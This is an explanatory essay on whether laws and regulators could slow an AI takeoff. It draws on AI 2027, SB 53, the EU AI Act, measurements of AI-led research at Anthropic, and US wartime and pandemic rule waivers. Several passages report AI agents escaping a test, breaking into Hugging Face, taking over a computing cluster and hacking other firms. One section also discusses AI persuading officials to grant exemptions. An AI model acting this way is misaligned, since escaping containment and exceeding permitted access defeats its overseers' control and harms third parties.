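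Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials who distrusted each other coordinated constantly against a common enemy. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in regular contact. Such contact might help with disputes over new techniques, which a fixed treaty text would handle badly. But Germany was an obvious enemy, whereas governments would first have to agree that uncontrolled AI was a common threat.

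Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Lawfare host Kevin Frazier noted that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which governments do nothing, from 30% to 20%. He changed them after OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

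Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

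If he is right, rivalry is a much weaker reason to avoid domestic regulation than the officials in *AI 2027* believe. The argument works best while China is behind, because once it caught up it would no longer need to copy American research. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Plan A's openness, which would give Chinese companies more to copy. Plan A is meant to solve that problem by making both countries obey the same ceiling.

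The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Its full headline also cautioned against counting them out. Talks between the leaders are a necessary start, but letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers would be a much larger step.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that Plan S, the shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A". Under Plan S, major countries would ban AI research, and computer scientists would come to view such research much as biologists view human cloning. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough. Cloning a person is a fairly distinct act, but the line between banned and legitimate computer science would be blurry, and enforcing it could require massive surveillance. Growth would also be much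 lower under a ban, so governments would have less money to keep voters happy with it. Plan A avoids some of these problems by licensing chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas.

### Stories in which the law reacts to events

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) has no grand agreement of this kind. AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, yet the economy grows by only around 5% a year in the early 2030s. People still run companies and governments and make the real strategic decisions, while AI systems do a vast amount of work under them. L explains that the systems still need expensive experiments, and that after a certain point a lack of intelligence holds back hardly anything. In the early 2030s, the systems are also only about as good as people at long tasks with no clear measure of success.

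That last limit matters for rules that require a human to sign off on a decision. If a doctor or permit official still understands some things better than the AI, checking its work is useful, so the rule has little downside and is easier to defend. If the check adds nothing, the rule only causes delay, and the pressure to drop it grows. Human authority in L's story therefore depends partly on what AI cannot yet do, and anyone who expects AI to pass that limit sooner should expect sign-off rules to come under attack sooner.

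L also relies on politicians. He expects the American government to stay in control of the AI companies because politicians are good at recognizing threats to their own power. He thinks ordinary people are protected largely by how each country's leaders see themselves, the Americans as lovers of freedom and the Chinese as heirs to a civilization. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party promises after an internal power struggle that at least a billion Han Chinese people will always exist and be free to have children. This is a new legal barrier, but its strength would depend on the party's willingness to keep the promise. It protects people who have lost their economic value and has little to do with competition with the United States.

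*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre stopped updating the content in April 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Regulation isn't one of these main differences, so new laws mostly appear as responses to events.

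The clearest case is an ending called "Decentralised mayhem", in the scenario where progress seems to have plateaued. In late 2027 an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. European governments decide not to restrict such models, because public services use them to cut costs while keeping sensitive data at home. In December a research group breaks the safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

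By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have hastily passed matching laws that ban the open publication of any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The limit is strict, since the largest public models in the story had exceeded ten times that amount two years earlier. It also comes too late for the model that caused the trouble, because nobody can recall the copies.

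Poor relations between the powers do not prevent these laws, but they do weaken enforcement, because governments often ignore hackers who attack the other side. In the plateau scenario, the idea of an AI arms race has already faded by 2027, after defense analysts conclude that the systems won't provide a decisive military edge. Governments might find a shared ban much harder to accept if they still believed that one of them could win.

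The same scenario's happier ending, "A bright winter", leaves more of the old law in place. Doctors use AI for diagnosis "in regions where it's legal" and learn to check its recommendations. The slower pace gives most people time to adapt. Medical rules still differ by region because no crisis or breakthrough gives anyone a strong reason to replace them.

Another of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, "Big AI", shows how large AI companies can profit from a new restriction. Deepfake crises push the United States toward limiting open models by 2027, while investors demand closed ones. A few large companies consolidate their control, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. China is behind because it lacks hardware. Voters would see a ban on open models as tougher regulation, but it would also remove some of these companies' cheapest competitors.

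The Government Office for Science built its British scenarios from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It therefore set the level of cooperation at the start, while foreign regulation mostly follows from the combination of outcomes it chose for the six. The scenarios leave out UK policy, including regulation.

Two of the scenarios assume the same level of AI, which matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, international standards keep the systems mostly secure, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, cooperation is weaker, businesses remove people from most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad. The pair shows that fast AI progress need not lead to weak rules, but it can't show that cooperation causes the better outcome, because the office's method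 excludes combinations that seem incoherent. For the first edition, experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative scenarios. Take-Off has stronger AI and weak cooperation, and race dynamics make safety a lower priority.

### Clinical trials in a decade of fast progress

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a future of very fast progress in which much of the law stays in place. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He expects them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. They could not do it in weeks, because research needs more than intelligence. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and physics sets limits. In 2026, Amodei proposed new laws for AI companies.

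Amodei also lists human constraints, including the legal requirements for clinical trials. An AI system that shared human values would not break the law to get around them. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back, so he doesn't assume that a useful invention will be allowed.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need many patients and a long time to tell whether it helps. A drug with a large effect is easier to test, and regulators can approve it sooner. The mRNA COVID vaccines took about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He believes even a year per drug would fit his forecast, because researchers could run many trials at once.

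The length of a trial matters most when one result has to guide the next experiment. In a decade, researchers could go through ten rounds if each trial took a year, but only one if each took ten years. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on drug approval becoming several times faster than it usually is today, but not on abolishing it.

He suggests that AI could help improve the trial system, create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary. The new jurisdictions would resemble special economic zones for medicine, which *AI 2027* never describes. Patients might travel there for treatment, as some already travel abroad for surgery, and regulators at home would have to decide whether to accept the trial results.

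Alexander gives the law similar weight, calling regulation in *My AI Opinions* a very strong argument for a longer gap between what AI can do and its effects on the world. He weighs this against the argument, also made by Narayanan and Kapoor's critics, that AI can organize its own adoption, and he expects this effect to dominate once AI becomes superintelligent. Amodei similarly thinks intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around most obstacles, though they won't disappear.

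In his essay, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by limiting their access to chips, which would mean more regulation of trade. He does not use rivalry with China as a reason to relax drug approval. His case for faster approval relies on treatments being very effective. If AI instead produced thousands of drugs that were only slightly better than existing ones, regulators would still need large, slow trials to tell which of them worked.

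## Whether legal barriers matter if the takeoff happens inside AI companies

Most of the legal barriers in these scenarios apply when somebody uses AI to treat a patient, advise a client or build a factory. An AI company that uses its models to develop better models does none of those things. If that process alone could produce superintelligence, laws on the use of AI would hardly change when it arrived, though they would affect what happened afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research alone could produce it, because they think AI has to learn from use in the world, where those laws apply.

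### Research that needs no permit

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the slow feedback loop that skeptics expect. AI systems get slightly smarter, automate slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the new chips to get smarter again. Each round has to wait for construction and permits, so the process takes decades. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop doesn't depend on the outside economy, because AI systems find better algorithms for chips the company already has. Alexander writes that algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020, so he estimates that a tenfold gain in algorithms would mean a fivefold gain overall, even without new chips.

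Skeptics reply that researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. The forecasters asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most expected a modest speedup. Alexander thinks such gains would compound into superintelligence within about a year. The company would then have "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Its products might not even be very good, because it would rather spend computing power on research than on customers. But the survey supports the first round of improvement better than later ones. If each discovery is harder than the last, the gains could shrink instead of compounding.

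The AI Futures Project expresses the speedup as a multiplier. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning it makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, so it is much harder to raise than an engineer's coding speed.

### How much of the research AI already does

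Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's research done by AI. Its Claude models led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude-based systems studied and rated about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records, so the company was using its own product to assess its work. The share of tasks is also an imperfect guide to speed, since the tasks that still need people may take up most of the time.

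The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

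The AI Futures Project reacted by shortening its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

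Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more chips for training, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

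rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stayed the same, labor would have to increase four to nine times (the square of two to three). She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

The evidence is mixed. IFP, an American policy think tank, notes that the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its independent benchmarks as of August 2026. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Epoch's and METR's findings could both be right, because METR saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. That would fit the fast-takeoff view, in which acceleration starts where the public can't see it. But METR studied one company over about a year, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.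 The study supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research without a permit, but it provides much less evidence about whether such research could reach superintelligence without learning from hospitals, factories and customers.

### Laws that apply before release

Ordinary building and energy law can still limit the chips available for research. IFP mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centers and asks Congress to ensure that companies can build them. Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of what such a ban would do. Ten times the labor makes discoveries come about 3.2 times as fast, or about 2.2 times as fast with half the computing power. The true loss would be larger, because AI researchers run on chips too. Still, a construction ban would leave existing chips running, so it could slow a takeoff without preventing one.

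California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, explicitly covers companies' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

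The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but not when only its own staff use it. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, even when they involve internal models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were unreleased models, and they also took over a company computing cluster. But the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. An escape that injures nobody counts only if it causes damage on the scale of $1 billion, or if the model deceives its developer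 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act does not mention internal deployment, so whether the act covers it depends on the act's definitions. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the act covers most internal use. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that used a model only in its San Francisco offices could argue that this is not use in the Union, but another clause may still cover the company if people in the EU use the system's output.

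One of the two exemptions that matter for automated research covers systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers it narrow and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work to develop a product. A small model built to study deception might qualify, but a general model that helps build next year's product probably would not.

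According to Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, the other exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. It is hard to tell when that happens for a model like Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain uses for research while updating it every day.

A separate passage in the act spares companies some duties when they use their own general-purpose model for purely internal processes. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the category meant for the most capable systems. Investigators may soon test these readings. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by October 2026 after their agents hacked other firms, but lawyers disputed how far the act reaches.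 Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Neither law requires a company to get permission before using AI to do its research, and neither limits how fast that research may go. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a restriction. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find such risks acceptable. The bypass argument therefore needs correcting, because the law already covers automated research in part, though mostly by having companies assess and report on it.

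Reporting could still matter. Alexander expects safety in a fast takeoff to depend on a handful of company insiders. He thinks published safety cases could raise the number of people checking a company's plans from tens to hundreds. California's confidential summaries add only a few state officials to that number.

Strict rules on products could also unintentionally speed up internal research if nothing comparable governed it. A company that couldn't sell its best model would have more chips free to develop the next one. But it would also earn less money to buy chips, so the net effect on its pace is uncertain. IFP wants talent and computing power to move the other way, from the riskiest internal research toward useful products and safety work.

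### The arithmetic of a delay

A company that had built superintelligence in its data centers would still need factories, and the law could hold those up. Suppose an unregulated robot economy doubles every year, about as fast as the zones in *AI 2027*'s race ending, and a legal dispute delays its start by two years. It misses two doublings, so at any later date it is a quarter of the size it would have been. In general, a delay of d years leaves an economy with a doubling time of T years at this fraction of its potential size:

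2^(−d/T)

| Doubling time | Size after a two-year delay, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% |
| 1 year | 25% |
| 5 years | 76% |
| 20 years | 93% |

In every row, the economy reaches any given size two years late. For a country without rivals, that delay is the only harm. It would be serious for people who died before a cure arrived, but the country would end up in the same place. If a rival started on time and both economies doubled every year, the rival's economy would be four times as large. That could be decisive if the rival used its lead to win a war or claim scarce resources. If the rival instead ran short of land or energy and stopped growing, the slower country could catch up about two years later.

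A rule that slows every round of construction eventually reduces growth more than a single delay at the start. If permits add six months to each one-year doubling, after six years the economy is a quarter of the size it would have been without them, the same as with the two-year delay. After ten years it is a tenth, while the two-year delay still leaves it at a quarter. Builders in a special economic zone would therefore gain more from a lasting exemption than from quick approval of their first factory.

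The speed of development matters too. If a capability takes twenty years to develop, officials can do much of their work in the meantime, and even a two-year review that began at the end would add only a tenth to the wait. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in one year, the same review lasts twice as long as the takeoff. By the time officials finished, the company would have a far more capable system than the one they started reviewing.

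How long a legal barrier lasts therefore affects the outcome when only permission is missing and a rival can use the delay to gain a lasting advantage. If no rival can do that, the barrier only postpones the outcome, and if the technology takes longer than getting permission, it may cause no delay at all.

### Persuading officials to grant exemptions

The two-year delay might never happen if advanced AI could talk officials out of it. Alexander thinks it could, and suggests on Astral Codex Ten that an AI system might learn to persuade from fewer conversations than a person needs. He compares the most charismatic politicians to the fastest sprinter because both are extreme cases in a large population, and argues that it would be a strange coincidence if either had reached the limit of what is possible. The *AI 2027* forecasters debated whether to include superhuman persuasion and only weakly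 predict it.

The comparison makes it plausible that AI could be more persuasive than any person, but not that persuasion alone could remove a law, because a convinced official still needs the authority to act. Persuasion would probably help an AI system most in getting a waiver that one department can grant, like Utah's for prescription renewals, and least in getting an exemption that needs a new statute and has to survive a court challenge.

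Opponents could also use AI to argue their side, unless the company kept its best model to itself, as it would at least at first in an internal takeoff. The company would then have to let officials talk to the model, which under SB 53 would generally count as deploying it and require a transparency report.

AI companies would find it harder to win legal exemptions if a frightened public wanted more restrictions. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP expects voters and political leaders to demand action if serious risks appear, and warns that the resulting policies could be badly designed or draconian.

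### AI inside the agencies

Even without exemptions, AI could shorten legal delays by helping officials read applications, as it does for new medicines in *AI 2027*. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from that reading.

Testing a new drug in people typically takes six to eight years. The US Food and Drug Administration then aims to review a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six, counted from 60 days after submission. If the trials take seven years and the review takes one, an instant review would shorten the total by an eighth. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa and announced vouchers meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. Giving every new drug a voucher would not shorten the trials.

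Some trial time also goes to paperwork, such as contracts with hospitals and approval by ethics boards. AI could speed these up and help find suitable patients. But a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. Researchers could measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor size, if the regulator accepted it as a sign of benefit. The regulator would then be changing the evidence it requires, not just reviewing it faster. Amodei's hope for trials of a year or less likewise depends mostly on drugs with larger effects.

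For energy projects, by contrast, permits can take several times as long as construction, based on Aschenbrenner's figures for gas power. If approval took eight years of a ten-year project, cutting the approval time by three quarters would save six years, but construction would still take two.

Even in energy, officials spend only part of the approval time reading. Public hearings, notice periods and lawsuits also take time, and a legislature or court would have to change the rules for those. AI would also help companies file more applications and opponents write more objections. If an agency's workload grew as fast as its capacity, applicants would wait as long as before.

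### Observations that would settle the point

If the superhuman AI researcher forecast for 2027 does not appear that year, that would be stronger evidence against the forecast's timing than against its mechanism. A better test would be to put a model that had learned mostly inside a company to work in an unfamiliar hospital or factory. If it worked reliably from the start, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that AI has to learn from wide use. If it excelled at mathematics and code but needed years of correction on the job, laws restricting its use would also slow the technology's development. IFP lists this failure of skills to transfer among the possible limits on automated research.

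Independent benchmarks should also show whether the acceleration METR found is real and general. The progress Epoch AI measures should speed up as Anthropic releases the models METR saw, and other companies' progress should speed up too if automated research works for them. If progress stayed at the old rate while AI led most of the research, something else, such as computing power or data, would be limiting it.

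It would also be useful to record the delay between internal use and release. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If progress sped up, the same delay would leave the public further behind. If companies kept their best research systems private for a year or more and still improved quickly, they would evidently not need customers to make progress.

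For the legal half of the question, the most informative event would be a company delaying internal use of a model because a regulator objected. The EU investigations could lead to such a delay if officials decide that the AI Act covers internal use. If companies only paid fines and filed reports while their research continued at the same speed, Alexander's argument would still hold in practice, even though the law formally applied to their internal work.

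## Whether war and rivalry have made governments waive rules before

Several takeoff scenarios assume that a government afraid of a rival will quickly lift its ordinary rules. The United States faced comparable pressure in the Second World War, the energy shortage of 1973 and the COVID pandemic of 2020, and each time it waived some rules, occasionally within weeks. But most of the waivers covered the government's own purchases, a single project or a limited period, and during the war the government also imposed controls much stricter than the rules it suspended.

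### Ford's bomber factory

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, uses Willow Run, a factory that Ford built in Michigan to make B-24 bombers, as his main precedent for very fast automation. He writes that it was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. He credits nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories, but doesn't mention waived regulations.

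Ford broke ground on the Willow Run bomber plant on 18 April 1941, five weeks after receiving a first contract worth $3.4 million, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Workers poured the last concrete for the adjoining airport on 4 December, three days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The first Ford-built bomber left the line in September 1942. In April 1944 the plant made 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant* by The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum.

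These dates make it hard to attribute the speed of construction to emergency law. Congress had let the military negotiate some contracts without competitive bids since the summer of 1940, which may have helped Ford get its order quickly, but it passed the much broader War Powers Acts only after the airport was finished. Ford also didn't need an exemption from federal environmental review, which began in 1970, and Henry Ford already owned the farmland for the airfield. Willow Run was built fast when few rules stood in the way, so it provides little evidence of how fast a government could lift the rules that a new factory faces today.

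After finishing its first bomber, the plant took 19 months to reach a rate of one an hour, and permits had little to do with that delay. The government kept changing the bomber's design, and each change required expensive work on the assembly line. Ford also struggled to keep workers, hiring 2,900 people and losing 3,100 in one month, partly because gasoline and tire rationing made the drive from Detroit difficult. The first dormitory for workers didn't open until February 1943.

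AI managers might hire and train people better than Ford did. But the design problem could be worse in *AI 2027*, because AI systems that improved their robot designs every few weeks would give the factories a constant reason to stop and retool. The rationing also counts against the expectation that a race will remove obstacles, since this wartime control made a wartime factory harder to staff.

### Purchasing rules waived on conditions

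The fastest broad waiver of the war covered government purchasing. On 18 December, 11 days after Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, which let the president authorize agencies to sign and amend contracts without following the usual contract laws. Nine days later, *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) freed the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission from advertising their contracts, taking competitive bids and requiring bonds.

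Congress and the president attached several conditions. They banned contracts that paid a percentage of the final cost, because a supplier could then earn more by spending more. If an agency paid a supplier's costs plus a fixed fee, the fee normally couldn't exceed 7% of the estimated cost. On a job estimated at $100 million, the supplier would normally earn at most $7 million, even if the cost doubled. Agencies had to report their contracts to the president at least every three months, and every contract had to forbid racial and religious discrimination.

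The *Second War Powers Act, 1942*, passed that March, went further. It let the government occupy land as soon as it asked a court to condemn it, before the court had settled the case. It also relaxed safety law by letting the secretaries of war and the navy have navigation and ship inspection laws waived whenever they thought the war required it. But Congress was still careful about the states. It let federal regulators direct how trucking companies used their equipment, but not in violation of state limits on truck size and weight.

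Most of the 1942 act was due to expire at the end of 1944, and the 1941 power over contracts was to end six months after the war, but neither limit held completely. Congress was still amending the 1942 act's powers over scarce materials in 1947. The contract waiver appears almost word for word in the U.S. Code's *Authorization; official approval; Congressional action* (2000), except that its stated purpose is now "national defense" instead of the war. A president who wanted to buy AI systems quickly could therefore use a waiver that Congress first approved in the days after Pearl Harbor, though it would not help a factory owner who needed a pollution permit.

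### Antitrust law suspended one certificate at a time

Wartime production required companies to share plans and divide up work, which antitrust law often forbids. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, Attorney General Robert Jackson announced that industry committees approved by defense officials would be safe from antitrust charges, according to TIME. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt went further and shelved antitrust suits that interfered with production. He also wanted more time to bring cases, so that guilty companies could still be punished after the war, as TIME's *U.S. At War* reported.

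Companies got firmer protection in June 1942, when the U.S. Congress (1942) added an antitrust section to a law on small businesses. The head of the War Production Board, which ran the industrial side of the war, could certify that a particular act was necessary for the war, and nobody could then sue or prosecute the companies for it under antitrust law. He first had to consult the attorney general, who published each certificate and reported to Congress at least every 120 days. According to the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. App § 1112* (2012), Congress repealed the section on 25 July 1947, almost two years after the fighting ended.

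During the Korean War the government tried to mobilize industry while enforcing antitrust law. Abrams (1952), in *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency*, describes the results from inside the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Government officials had to call and chair industry committee meetings, set the agenda and make all the decisions, but some committees met without a government chairman, and many made decisions themselves. By September 1951 the department had listed 18 improper practices.

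The aluminum industry shows how little influence the antitrust lawyers had on production. Three companies made all the country's primary aluminum. The attorney general wanted new producers to receive the remaining 174,000 tons of planned capacity, but the mobilization agencies had not adopted the division's recommendations when Abrams wrote. His account is credible here because he worked for the division and had reason to present it as influential. If AI companies merged their research under a national program, officials might similarly consult the antitrust lawyers and then go ahead regardless.

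### Labor laws that stayed

Labor law is a harder test of the race argument, because shorter hours and higher wages directly affect production. In *The Impact of the War upon Labor Law*, David Ziskind, a Labor Department lawyer, followed the fight over these rules up to the summer of 1942. He explains that early defense bills would have accidentally removed minimum wages from government contracts, because they bypassed the bidding process through which the wage rules took effect. Congress amended the bills to keep the minimum wages. Roosevelt's order on contracts likewise kept in force four labor laws covering wages, hours, working conditions and kickbacks.

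The federal Eight Hour Law had forbidden workdays longer than eight hours on public works. From 1940, Congress allowed overtime on defense work at one and a half times normal pay. In December 1942, *Executive Order 9290* (Roosevelt, 1942) suspended the limit for laborers and mechanics whom the War Department employed on essential public works, again on condition that they received the higher rate.

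Employers and newspapers wanted to abolish overtime pay, and in February 1942 a member of Congress proposed repealing the overtime rules in 17 laws. Officials from the war agencies testified that most war plants already ran about 48 hours a week and that production didn't depend on the change. The bill failed decisively. With time and a half after 40 hours, a 48-hour week cost as much as 52 hours at the normal rate, or about 8% more per hour on average. A government spending almost without limit could easily afford that, which helps explain the officials' position.

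In March 1942, Roosevelt complained that many Americans apparently believed the law limited the working week to 40 hours, according to a newspaper report, *Labour Front*. The law was less strict than that. A government under pressure may sometimes need to explain a rule rather than waive it.

States had stricter limits. According to Ziskind, 44 states restricted women's working hours, 20 banned night work by women and 38 banned Sunday work. In January 1942 state and federal officials agreed to relax such rules through permits instead of repealing them. An employer would apply, the state would investigate, and the permit would cover a fixed number of workers for a fixed time. In an emergency the state could issue the permit first and investigate later. New York and Louisiana also required employers to show that they could not find other workers and that the arrangement protected workers' health.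 Utah's waiver for Doctronic's prescription renewals works in much the same way.

The officials decided to keep enforcing safety laws, since accidents would reduce production, and saw no need yet to weaken child labor laws. Workers gave up some benefits without a change in the law. The main union federations dropped their claims to double pay for ordinary weekend and holiday shifts, and *Executive Order 9240* (Roosevelt, 1942) then extended that concession to all war work. But Ford signed its first union contract in 1941, soon after construction at Willow Run began.

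Labor did lose one important fight in June 1943, when Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto to restrict strikes in war industries. But the law gave the government more power over workers and unions, so it hardly counts as deregulation.

### Controls that the war added

Officials waived bidding rules for military suppliers but also took away many decisions that companies had made for themselves. The *Second War Powers Act, 1942* let the president allocate any scarce material or facility and make companies accept defense orders ahead of their other business. Officials could inspect a company's premises and books to enforce these powers. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

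The Price Control Act of January 1942 let the government set maximum prices. The administration persuaded Congress to leave wages out, but a board appointed by the president soon began limiting those too. In February the government stopped civilian car production, and in April it began requiring permission for most construction not essential to the war. A business that could have built a shop or a warehouse freely in 1941 now needed federal permission, so in this case the war added a rule rather than removing one.

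Car companies had workers, machines and steel available for military production partly because the government banned civilian car production in 1942. Consumers in *AI 2027* presumably still want cars, so converting most of the industry to making robots in a few months might take a similar ban, in addition to any waiver for the new factories.

The government dismantled most of these controls after the war, though not immediately. In April 1947 President Truman ordered the Office of Temporary Controls to close by 30 June, according to the U.S. Code. In 1950 Congress revived many of the powers through the *Defense Production Act*.

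### An Alaskan pipeline and a border wall

Congress has also exempted a private project from environmental review. Oil companies announced a huge oil discovery on Alaska's north coast in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline of about 800 miles to a southern port. Environmental groups sued in March 1970, soon after NEPA, the federal environmental review law, took effect, and a judge halted the project in April. The Interior Department finished its environmental study in March 1972. In February 1973 an appeals court blocked the permits because the builders needed a wider corridor than a 1920 law allowed on federal land.

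Besides changing the permitted width of the pipeline's right-of-way, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act ordered officials to issue the permits without further review under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also barred nearly all lawsuits. Opponents could still claim that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but they had only 60 days to file. On 17 July 1973 the Senate split 49–49 on the provision that blocked the environmental suits, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. President Nixon signed the act on 16 November, about a month after Arab oil producers began their embargo.

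The embargo probably made the final votes easier, but the decisive Senate vote came three months before it, when fear of foreign dependence was already strong enough to produce a tie. In exchange for the exemption, Congress made tanker owners and a new industry fund liable for up to $100 million in damages from a spill, regardless of fault. The oil companies paid five cents a barrel into the fund.

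Oil began to flow in June 1977. The legal dispute had lasted over three and a half years, somewhat longer than the main construction work. The delay had some benefit. The companies had planned to bury nearly all of the pipe, but warm oil would have thawed the frozen ground in many places, so engineers eventually put more than half of the pipeline above ground. If Congress had waived the review in 1970, the oil might have arrived sooner, but through a much less reliable pipe.

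The exemption covered one pipeline and left NEPA in force for all other projects. Congress did something similar in 2023, when it approved the remaining permits for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline in the Appalachians and barred most lawsuits against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the same kind of relief for the power plants and transmission lines that a huge AI cluster would need. These cases suggest he could get it for a few named projects, but they are weaker evidence that he could get a general exemption, which would have many more opponents.

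A broader American waiver, under the REAL ID Act of 2005, lets the secretary of homeland security set aside any legal requirement that would delay construction of barriers on the Mexican border. In 2008 the secretary waived more than 30 laws, including environmental laws, along roughly 470 miles of the border. Opponents can bring only constitutional claims, again within 60 days.

This waiver power is the closest American model for the legal step missing from *AI 2027*, because it lets one official lift many rules at once in a defined area. However, it took an act of Congress, passed as part of a bill that also paid for the war in Iraq. The power applies to government construction, and Congress has never given an official the same power over private factories, which would compete with other businesses and employ far more people.

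### Medical rules in the pandemic

The COVID waivers are more relevant to AI in medicine. Before 2020, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient was in a rural area and had travelled to a clinic. On 6 March 2020, Congress gave officials the power to waive this rule, and they announced the waiver 11 days later. Telehealth rose from 0.1% of Medicare primary care visits in February to 43.5% in April, according to the Department of Health and Human Services.

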